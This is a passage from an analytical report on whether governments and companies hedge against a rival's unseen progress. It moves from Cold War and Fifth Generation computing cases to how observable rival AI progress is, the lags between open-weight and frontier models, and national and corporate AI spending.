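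The government approved a very broad response anyway. On 15 July 1985 it authorised two groups of programmes. D-20 covered ground-based missile defences, including the system around Moscow, and SK-1000 covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The stated aim was to have a technical base ready by 1995 in case the country needed a multi-layered defence. The decision did not commit the government to deploying anything, so it was explicitly an investment in latent capability.

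Most of the projects were old, because the defence industry had taken the opportunity to relabel existing work. SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet satellite and launcher programme then under way. One of its main projects, a space-based laser called Skif, dated from 1976. The industry rushed to put a test version into orbit, although it had no suitable laser. The government cancelled most of the planned experiments to protect its arms negotiations, and in May 1987 the spacecraft failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

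By then Soviet engineers had found ways to get missiles through an American shield that were cheaper than building a matching one. They studied engines that burned for a shorter time, missile bodies that rotated to spread a laser's heat, and a missile with eight separate second stages, which would give the defence many more targets early in flight. Other projects were meant for attacking the satellites the shield depended on. Most of these measures used proven technology. The government approved them in 1987, mainly as contingency plans in case arms control failed or the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences.

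Podvig thinks these plans helped Soviet leaders negotiate reductions in nuclear weapons, because the leaders knew they could respond in time if the shield ever appeared. The hedges in the RAND game had the same effect. But the earlier programmes of 1985 had strengthened the officials and designers who gained from confrontation, and political leaders doubted they could control them. Plans on paper seem to have supported restraint better than projects with large staffs.

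SDI never produced the shield Reagan described. Podvig finds no sign that responding to it measurably strained the Soviet economy, since few projects were new and most never got beyond designs on paper. However, he gives no total in roubles, and one official's papers cannot cover all military spending. Some of the work also continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Designers tested a gliding warhead in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to a later American missile defence.

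### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a plan for "fifth generation" computers that would reason, understand ordinary language and draw on large stores of knowledge. The project began in 1982, ran for ten years and cost about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million. Japanese companies had just taken much of the market for memory chips, and Western governments feared the same would happen in computing as a whole.

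This fear had almost nothing to do with hidden progress. Japan announced its goals at an international conference, and its researchers published their work. Foreigners therefore knew what the Japanese were attempting, though nobody could tell whether it would succeed.

Three large programmes followed. In the United States, DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The initiative funded chips, new computer designs and AI software, as well as military applications such as a self-driving vehicle. DARPA's computing staff had wanted a larger programme before the Japanese announcement, but the announcement made it easier to persuade Congress to pay. Britain's Alvey programme, also begun in 1983, cost about £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest. The European Community's ESPRIT began in 1984 with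 a first phase of about 1.5 billion ECU (the accounting currency that preceded the euro), half of it from the companies and institutes taking part.

The Japanese researchers built working parallel computers designed for logical inference, but found few users for them. Ordinary processors were improving so fast that specialised machines soon lost their advantage. By 1992, when the main project ended, most observers regarded it as a commercial failure. In the West, DARPA had by then shifted much of its effort towards fast general-purpose computing, and Alvey had finished in the late 1980s. ESPRIT continued regardless, through further phases until 1998, as a form of industrial policy.

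All of these programmes divided their funding among chips, software and applications, but their AI work largely shared Japan's assumption that machines would become intelligent by applying logical rules to knowledge that people had written down. Neural networks, which learn from examples and underlie today's frontier models, received little money until DARPA began a modest programme at the end of the decade. If Japan had achieved a breakthrough with neural networks, the three responses would have provided chips and trained engineers but few people who understood the method.

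### Forecasts that were too high and too low

The missile gap left many American commentators with the impression that their government always exaggerated Soviet strength. According to *Are you really in a race?*, American estimates of 1954–57 also exaggerated the Soviet bomber force. They predicted hundreds of long-range bombers, but the Soviet Union had 30 of the main type in 1956 and built only 93 in all. The United States increased its own bomber fleet to more than 2,500 over the same years.

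Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, thought the general rule was false. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) collected all 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that appeared in the Secretary of Defense's annual statements from 1962 onwards and whose dates had passed by mid-1972. Each forecast gave a low and a high figure, which he compared with the number of weapons American officials counted after deployment.

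In the 51 cases, the low figure never exceeded the actual number, the middle of the range exceeded it twice, and the high figure reached it only nine times.

| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Average middle forecast as a share of the actual force | As a share of the actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 47% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | not given |
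| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | not given |

The last column is the harder test. Officials making a forecast could already see many of the missile launchers that would count towards the total, including some under construction, so Wohlstetter also compared the further increase they predicted with the actual one. The Soviet Union added three times as many ICBMs as in the middle forecast and about twice as many submarine-launched missiles.

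Even the missile gap was an overestimate only of Soviet ICBMs. In the same years, the Americans greatly underestimated the number of shorter-range Soviet missiles aimed at Europe. For 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out in number, but that was little comfort to Americans or Europeans because the missiles threatened different places.

Wohlstetter's figures refute the claim that American officials always overestimated, but they are weaker evidence of a general tendency to underestimate. The 51 forecasts come from two defence secretaries in a single decade and often concern the same weapons in overlapping years, so one misjudgement about Soviet intentions could produce dozens of errors. American officials believed the Soviet Union would be content with enough missiles to destroy some cities, when it wanted at least to match the United States. Part of the Soviet increase may also have been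 a reaction to the American build-up that followed the missile gap. If so, the forecasters made the same mistake as a hedger who assumes that a rival will not respond to the hedge.

The forecasts also cover the number of missiles but not their quality. Podvig's earlier article, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), examines the 1970s, when some American intelligence projections said the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most American missiles. Podvig concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles could do and that the window never existed. Officials thus underestimated the number of Soviet missiles in one decade and overestimated their capability in the next.

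Wohlstetter suggests that such swings occur partly because forecasters tend to overcorrect when an error becomes public. He thinks the exaggerated ICBM forecasts after Sputnik were partly a reaction to an earlier failure to expect a Soviet missile test so soon, and that embarrassment over the missile gap then encouraged the low forecasts of the 1960s. Planners who try to correct an earlier error may therefore make a larger one.

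He also denied that an overestimate must lead to more spending. A threat that looks overwhelming can make a response seem pointless. He cites Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, who rejected a large missile defence because the Soviet Union could overcome it. An underestimate can encourage an ambitious programme that would have looked futile with more accurate figures. In the basic rule, a larger threat raises the loss *L* but may lower *r*, the share of that loss the hedge can save. Koubi's reading of the same missile race, that the side that is behind spends more, applies only while that side thinks it can catch up.

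### Comparing the cases

| Case | Response | What the rival had | When the truth came out | What happened to the spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Four methods at first; nearly $2 billion in all | Research, but no serious bomb project | November 1944 | Continued until the bomb was ready |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Little urgency before the test; hydrogen bomb work after it | A working bomb, almost four years early | September 1949 | Rose steeply, partly because of the Korean War |
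| Soviet ICBMs | New agencies, education, missiles and submarines; no single total | Between 4 and 25 in 1961 | September 1961 | Continued through the 1960s |
| American biological weapons | Secret Soviet programme with tens of thousands of staff; cost unknown | No offensive programme after 1969 | About 1991 | Officially ended in 1992 |
| American missile defence | Two groups of mostly existing projects; cost unknown | Research, but no working shield | Gradually, from 1983 to 1987 | Laser work stopped; some missile work continued |
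| Japanese computers | About $1 billion in the US, £350 million in Britain, 1.5 billion ECU in Europe's first phase | Working prototypes with few users | By about 1992 | Changed direction or continued for other reasons |

In five of the six cases the rival had less than the government feared, but we can't conclude that five in six such fears are false, because these cases are famous for heavy spending or a great shock. A government that looked into a worry, found little and spent nothing would have left few traces, and so would one whose modest precautions worked. The cases are also connected. The surprise of 1949 made Americans more willing to believe in a missile gap, and the agency they created after Sputnik later ran the response to Japan.

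Secrecy makes some rows less reliable than others. Historians know a great deal about the Manhattan Project's budget, but Russia has kept much of the material on Soviet biological weapons closed. Podvig could correct the older account of SDI only because Kataev had kept copies and notes of official papers. Another archive could change the account again, particularly on cost and motive.

What happened to the spending is also hard to interpret, because the money bought things that were useful even without the feared rival. Scientific education after Sputnik helped civilian industry for decades, and Polaris made American forces harder to destroy, so some continued spending made sense even after the original reason had disappeared. But these benefits also gave agencies, companies and scientists a reason to defend their programmes, and an outsider could rarely tell a sound new purpose from an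 excuse to keep the money. The Soviet space laser is the only case with good evidence that leaders let a precaution lapse because they no longer thought it worth having, and they did so after finding a cheaper precaution and while pursuing an agreement.

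## How much of a rival's AI progress can be observed

By the 1960s the United States could count Soviet missile launchers in satellite photographs, and a launcher was good evidence of a missile. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show which model is running inside or how capable it is. To judge a rival's progress, a foreign government or a competitor has to combine partial evidence about an AI project's inputs with tests of the models it releases.

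### From chips to released models

Outsiders can estimate the world's supply of advanced AI chips fairly well, because a few companies design and manufacture most of them and publish their sales. Tracking where the chips go is harder. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

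Large data centres are difficult to hide. One with 100,000 chips needs about 140 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use, and satellites can see its cooling equipment and electrical substation. But a site training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, whose infrastructure is visible and has few other uses. The civilian and military uses of AI often rely on identical systems, so a government that finds a data centre learns little about its purpose.

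Competitors often know more than governments do about staff and methods. They interview and hire each other's researchers, who bring ideas with them, and they share suppliers and customers. Governments have satellites, customs records and spies, but a satellite can't photograph a new algorithm, which exists in code, notes and the heads of a few people. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Silence from AI companies is a much weaker clue because they already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

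Training runs and internal models are the hardest parts of a project to observe. A supplier of rented computing power can see the size and duration of a customer's run, but a developer that owns its data centre does not have to disclose either. Once the developer releases the model, anyone with access can test it.

### What computing power reveals

Governments watch chips and data centres partly because they hope computing power indicates capability. Data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, allow a rough check. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and Epoch AI also estimates how many calculations it took to train some of the models. The last two columns of this table are calculated on the assumption that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, roughly the figures for Nvidia's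 H100.

| Model | Release | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | ECI score | Chips for a 90-day run | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 | 161,000 | 225 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 | 21,000 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 | 1,900 | 2.6 |

Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computing power as GPT-5, which was released a month later, but scored slightly lower. Kimi K2.5, released by a Chinese start-up six months after Grok 4, matched it with about 1/86 of the computing power. The three scores are within each other's margins of error, and Epoch labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. But even if the estimate for Grok 4 were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have taken more than eight times as much computing power as Kimi K2.5.

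An observer who knows how many chips a developer has can infer some limits on what it can do. With 1,900 chips, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 21 years. The number of chips also limits how many experiments the developer can run and how many copies of a finished model it can use at once. But the observer can't tell from the count how much computation the developer needs to reach a given level of capability, because that depends on its methods.

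Training methods improve quickly, but researchers disagree about how quickly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3 times a year. Other published estimates are as high as 16 times a year or more. The estimates differ partly in what they count, since better training data and learning from other models can also reduce the computing power needed to match an earlier system.

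Suppose a government knows the exact size of a rival's cluster. After a year at the lower rate, the cluster could do what would have taken three such clusters at the start. At the higher rate, it could do what would have taken sixteen, or about five times as much. After two years, the multiples would be 9 and 256, which differ by a factor of about 28 even though the chip count is exact.

### How far the followers are behind

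Tests of released models provide the best public measurements of the gap between leaders and followers. Many of the followers are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI tests such models, as do two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models' cyber abilities in the summer. This report takes the figures from The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a later cyber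 result.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind closed ones, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the American frontier | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 behind the American model it matched | 6 overall, 4 on cyber |
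| The Decoder | AISI's figures for open-weight models on cyber | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Epoch's estimate of an average four-month lag depends on what counts as catching up. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on best estimates Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Because both scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher at least 5% of the time. If the open-weight model must instead have the higher best estimate, the average lag rises from four months to six.

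The choice of tests makes a larger difference. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch thinks developers of open-weight models may work harder to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

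Some private testers run Chinese models through outside providers, which may make the models perform worse. That does not explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on machines it rented itself and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

CAISI is not neutral. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. However, it chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and its estimate of eight months is close to the seven-month average that Epoch found by another method.

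The gap looks very small on some measures. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. We can't convert that 3% difference into months without knowing how quickly scores on the test rise. If the remaining questions are very hard, even a small difference may take a long time to close.

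A model can also be close to the frontier in general but far behind in the field that a government fears. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index in July 2026. A week after the model's launch, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well below the frontier in cyber capabilities. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20. The assessment was preliminary and used few tests, but it shows how quickly foreign governments can measure a model once they have access to it.

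A model some months behind the leading ones can still do harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap between American and Chinese models could widen again, to nine months, because of export controls on chips and U.S. efforts to stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

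In the running example, a $50 billion hedge could not pay for itself if an unprepared follower would catch up in less than 10 months. Most of the measured lags are shorter than that, but they come from followers that were already prepared. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had researchers, chips and years of experience, so their lags measure how quickly an actor catches up after making much of the investment. An actor without such preparation could take far longer, and the measurements do not show how long.

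### What developers have not released

Every lag in the table is between models that outsiders could test. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its list includes AI co-mathematician, a system that Google DeepMind described in May 2026 without releasing it.

Deployment lag, the time between a developer having a capability and outsiders being able to see it, can distort the gap in either direction. If a follower's released model matches one that the leader released eight months earlier, the real gap in reaching that capability is

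8 months + the leader's deployment lag − the follower's deployment lag

| Leader's deployment lag (months) | Follower's deployment lag (months) | Real gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |

If both sides hold models back for equally long, the gap between their released models accurately reflects the gap between their unreleased ones. A follower could catch up unnoticed only by holding its models back for much longer than the leader does. A commercial company would lose sales and attention by doing this, but a state project with no customers would not.

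Governments see their own companies' models more clearly than a rival's. CAISI tested leading American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities, but it had to download GLM-5.2 from a public website. A comparison based on this unequal access will overstate the domestic lead if the foreign developer has a better model that it hasn't released.

Evidence on deployment lag comes from individual models rather than regular measurement. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced its o3 model and published the first scores in December 2024, then released a version to the public nearly four months later, in April 2025. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Anthropic announced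 the model in April and at first offered it only to selected organisations.

These examples show that lags of several months occur, but they are not enough to establish a typical lag. Most of the dates are also late, because developers usually know a good deal about a model before they finish or announce it. A model that a company uses internally and never discloses would have the longest lag, but it would be missing from any average because it has no disclosure date.

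Even a tester with full access may underestimate a model. Since 2024, developers have built models that reason at length before answering. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), points out that this makes it harder to understand what a model can do. A model may fail a task after a little reasoning but succeed with much more computing power. An intelligence service that tests a rival's model with little computing power could therefore miss abilities that the rival uses every day in a large data centre.

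METR faced a different limit when it tested Mythos Preview. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the most capable systems. METR could estimate that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, but it could not measure how far the model's ability extended beyond that.

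### Spying, theft and copying

Intelligence services can fill some of these gaps by intercepting messages, breaking into computers or recruiting employees. An agency that stole a training log could see how far a project had got. If it stole the model's weights, it could learn the same thing and would also have the capability itself. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive.

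A thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it and can't learn from the weights alone how to build the next one. Stolen algorithms can help with every later model, but the thief must spend time and computing power training a model before benefiting from them.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, played between 2020 and 2024, in which people played governments and AI companies. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. This shows that people in those roles readily think of theft, but players risk nothing by ordering it, while real governments would have to weigh the risk of exposure and retaliation. The findings also rest on the recollections of three people who ran the games.

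Distillation is a cheaper way to copy a model. A developer sends a large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The Korea Times reports that three American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, said on 8 September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models in this way. The statement is an accusation by one side in the competition, and it does not establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. The leader can also learn from distillation attempts, since an unusual pattern of questions may reveal that a rival is trying to copy its model and which abilities the rival wants.

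Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so it helps followers approach the best released models but not one that the leader keeps to itself. Today's lags of four to eight months come from a period in which leaders sold access to most of their best models. Matching a rival's secret breakthrough would probably take longer, because followers could not query the model or even confirm that it existed.

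### How long a secret project could stay hidden

How long a secret AI project could stay hidden depends largely on whether it needs new buildings. A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would need only about 1,900 chips and 2.6 megawatts, which would fit easily inside an ordinary commercial data centre. A run the size of GPT-5's would fit in part of a large one. A 225-megawatt site built for a run like Grok 4's would be hard to conceal, but a developer that already owned a site of that size could change what it did there without altering the outside. These estimates leave out the experiments that come before a final run.

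In a simple model, outsiders have the same independent chance of discovering a project each month. One project does a three-month training run in an existing data centre, while another first spends 18 months on construction.

| Chance of discovery each month | Time until discovery is more likely than not (months) | Chance that the existing site stays secret | Chance that the new site stays secret |
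|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 94% | 65% |
| 5% | 14 | 86% | 34% |
| 10% | 7 | 73% | 11% |
| 20% | 3 | 51% | 1% |

If outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering each project in any given month, the one in the existing data centre will probably still finish unnoticed, but the one that needs a new building almost certainly won't. Employees could also reveal either project. If each of 300 employees has a 1 in 3,000 chance of giving the secret away in a given month, the monthly risk from employees alone is nearly 10%. A smaller team would be safer but might make slower progress.

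The model overstates how much an observer would detect, because analysts may not look again at a building they have classified as an ordinary data centre. Syria began building a secret nuclear reactor at Al Kibar in about 2001. American analysts noticed the building before 2007, but foreign governments established that it was a reactor only that year, with the help of photographs taken inside. A data centre has many more innocent explanations than a reactor, so a government may know for years where a rival's AI project is without knowing that the project exists.

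The following summarises what outsiders know about each part of a frontier AI project, assuming that no spy or defector has access to it.

| Part of the project | Foreign government | Competitor | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | Well | Well | Results on private tests and with more reasoning |
| Large data centres | Well | Roughly | What the chips inside are doing |
| Electric power | Well for large sites | Roughly | How much goes to training |
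| Chips | Roughly | Roughly | Smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity |
| Gap between released models | Roughly, within a few months | Roughly, within a few months | Choice of tests |
| Staff | Roughly | Well for senior researchers | Who has moved to secret work |
| Training runs | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Size, method and purpose |
| Algorithms | Hardly at all | Roughly, through hiring | Recent unpublished advances |
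| Internal models | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Whether they exist and how capable they are |

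## Whether governments and companies invest in AI for this reason

Governments and companies have good reason to hedge, because outsiders can see very little of a rival's training runs and internal models. Having a reason to hedge doesn't prove that they do, and heavy spending alone is poor evidence of it, because an actor that wanted only to profit or to win might spend just as much.

### What a hedging motive predicts

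A hedger spends money on approaches that have no near-term return, because one of them may turn out to be the rival's. It spends more when it becomes less sure what the rival is doing, without waiting for proof that the rival is ahead. It also accepts beforehand that much of the money will probably be wasted. Other motives lead to different behaviour:

| Motive | Approaches favoured | What makes spending rise | Likely reaction to good evidence that the rival is behind |
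|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Several, including some with no near-term return | Doubt about the rival | Spend less |
| Winning a race | The most promising | A close contest | Press the advantage or relax |
| Profit | Those that customers will pay for | Demand | Little change |
| Contracts, budgets or looser rules | Those that benefit the people asking | A threat that politicians believe in | Dispute the evidence |

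What officials fund is better evidence of their motives than what they say. Suppose an observer thinks a programme is equally likely to be a hedge or a favour to contractors. To use invented figures, suppose officials would cite the Chinese threat 90% of the time if the programme were a hedge and 80% of the time if it were a favour. Hearing them cite it would then raise the probability of a hedge only from 50% to 53%. If they would fund a method with no customers 60% of the time as a hedge but only 15% of the time as a favour, seeing such funding would raise the probability from 50% to 80%. Real speeches about China are also weak evidence, because nearly everyone who wants money for AI makes them.

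### The United States

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, described the country as being in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. That wording suggests the aim was to win, but some of the plan's roughly 90 proposals look like precautions. One was to fund research into entirely new kinds of AI, on the grounds that a future breakthrough could change the field as much as large language models had. Another was for defence and intelligence agencies to keep comparing American use of AI with that of rivals and to adjust their own programmes accordingly.

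The plan's clearest hedge was a proposal for the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Such agreements cost little in ordinary years and are valuable only in a crisis, when paying customers might otherwise be using most of the chips.

The plan itself provided no money, and the administration's budget did not match its interest in new kinds of AI. For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 57%. It tried to protect AI and quantum research, but unfamiliar methods often begin in other parts of mathematics, neuroscience and computing. A government seriously worried about an unforeseen method probably would not have proposed such a cut. Congress rejected most of it.

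In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI systems. His order called the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its budget is not comparable. In December the department announced a little more than $320 million for the mission, about what the four largest American technology investors spent on capital projects every seven hours in 2025. The mission mostly applies AI to fields such as fusion and materials, and its stated aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Achieving that would leave the country better prepared for many surprises, but it is an ordinary goal of science policy and would make sense without a rival.

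The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 came closer to a hedger's reasoning. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well an AI system does what its users intend). He was accepting a known disadvantage to avoid a larger, uncertain one. But most of the strategy concerns using existing technology faster. It set up seven leading projects, including drone swarms and AI agents for planning battles, and aimed to give the armed forces new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This protects against a rival that applies familiar AI first, but much less against one that finds a new algorithm, because the armed forces would have to wait for American companies to match it.

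Defence budgets show a similar preference. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 70% of it for flying drones. The Pentagon's requests for AI had already risen from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer. The timing of that earlier increase fits a hedge better, because few people then thought China was ahead and the government was not responding to proof of a Chinese lead. However, ChatGPT was released during the same period and gave the Pentagon another reason to want more AI.

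The Biden administration responded to the fear of a Chinese breakthrough mainly by trying to slow China down. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Transformer reports that some officials came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Those beliefs would justify an enormous hedge under the basic rule, because they make both *p* and *L* large. The officials instead tried to reduce *p* by making it harder for China to build AGI. The controls are therefore good evidence that they feared a breakthrough, but not that they prepared for one.

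### China

China's portfolio is more obviously broad. In October 2025 the Communist Party published its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other technologies that China still buys abroad. It also listed industries of the future, including quantum technology, fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through a robot or other body. The party wanted to develop all of these at once, although several will earn little for years.

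Most of the Chinese government's AI policy has a more immediate goal. The State Council's "AI Plus" programme, announced in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, consumer goods, public services and government, with more than 70% of the relevant devices and services using it by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government could set such targets without considering an American breakthrough, and Chinese officials usually explain the programme by its benefits to productivity.

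The sums are large but hard to add up because they mix state money, loans and private spending. China started a national AI investment fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That month, the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of finance over five years for AI companies and their suppliers, much of which borrowers will have to repay. Bank of America analysts estimated that China's total capital spending on AI would reach 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) in 2025, with more than half coming from the government.

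The best evidence of hedging comes from studies of Chinese AI research outside language models. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that many leading Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone can lead to general intelligence. The state funds several alternatives. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Zhu Song-Chun, tries to build systems that learn from little data and act on their own goals. The China Brain Project, which includes research on brain-inspired computing, started with about 5 billion yuan. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), Hannas, Chang and Chou described an effort to put AI in factories and services throughout the city, partly so that it can learn from a real environment.

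These projects rest on different assumptions from language models, so they could still succeed if language models stop improving. They are also cheap. The China Brain Project's initial budget was less than 1% of the Bank of America estimate for a single year. Such small investments resemble the "wild cards" that CNAS recommended to the Pentagon.

But China may have reasons other than hedging against America for holding a portfolio of this kind. It had made brain science a national priority by 2016, well before American language models became impressive, and many of the scientists involved think their own methods will win. Chip shortages also make methods that need less computing power more attractive. China may also be behaving like the laggard in Cabral's model, which takes a different path to catch up. Chinese officials call this "changing lanes to overtake", which suggests that they want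 to win rather than insure themselves.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's different direction to constraints on its industry and to the government's policy priorities. If Chinese developers are competing mainly in other kinds of progress, their lower spending on the largest models may reflect different priorities rather than carelessness about American breakthroughs.

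### South Korea and Britain

South Korea offers an unusually clear example of parallel research, close to the kind Nelson modelled. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, most of them led by large companies, to develop general-purpose models with state support. It planned to spend about 530 billion won ($380 million), test the teams every six months and drop the weaker ones until two remained in 2027. In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams. One, led by the internet company Naver, had used part of a Chinese model, and the ministry judged its work not independent enough.

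The emphasis on independence shows that the South Korean government is insuring against having to rely on American or Chinese models, which their owners could withdraw, restrict or make more expensive. A foreign breakthrough would make that dependence worse, but the danger exists without one. All five teams also built broadly similar language models, so they could fail together if a rival found a different method.

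Britain has made a smaller investment that covers a wider range of technologies. In 2024 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £42 million programme to find AI hardware that could cut the cost of training a thousandfold, including designs very different from today's chips. Most will probably fail, which the agency has accepted from the start. However, the agency exists to fund risky research in many fields, and its case for this programme has little to do with a rival's progress.

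### Companies and the risk of spending too little

Companies provide most of the money. According to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the four companies' capital spending was $410 billion in 2025, and they planned to spend 77% more in 2026. These totals include warehouses and ordinary computing as well as AI. By July the plans had grown again. Fortune reported about $220 billion for Amazon, and SiliconANGLE reported $195–205 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

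Executives have defended this spending in terms that sound like hedging. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said a week later that he would rather build capacity before he needed it than too late. In September 2025 he said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow.

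A company can reason this way without fearing a rival's breakthrough. Suppose it loses $10 billion if it builds a data centre that stands idle, and $40 billion if customers want one it hasn't built. It should build if the chance that customers will want the data centre is above 20%, so sound decisions will often leave it with too much capacity. An electricity company faces the same choice when it decides how many power stations it needs for a cold winter. Pichai added that Alphabet could find other uses for surplus equipment, which reduces the likely waste and strengthens the case for building, again without reference to a rival.

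Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to other firms, so they can point to actual demand. Google's cloud business had about $155 billion of unfilled orders in late 2025. Some of these orders come from AI developers that are afraid of falling behind, so the cloud companies may earn ordinary profits from their customers' precautions.

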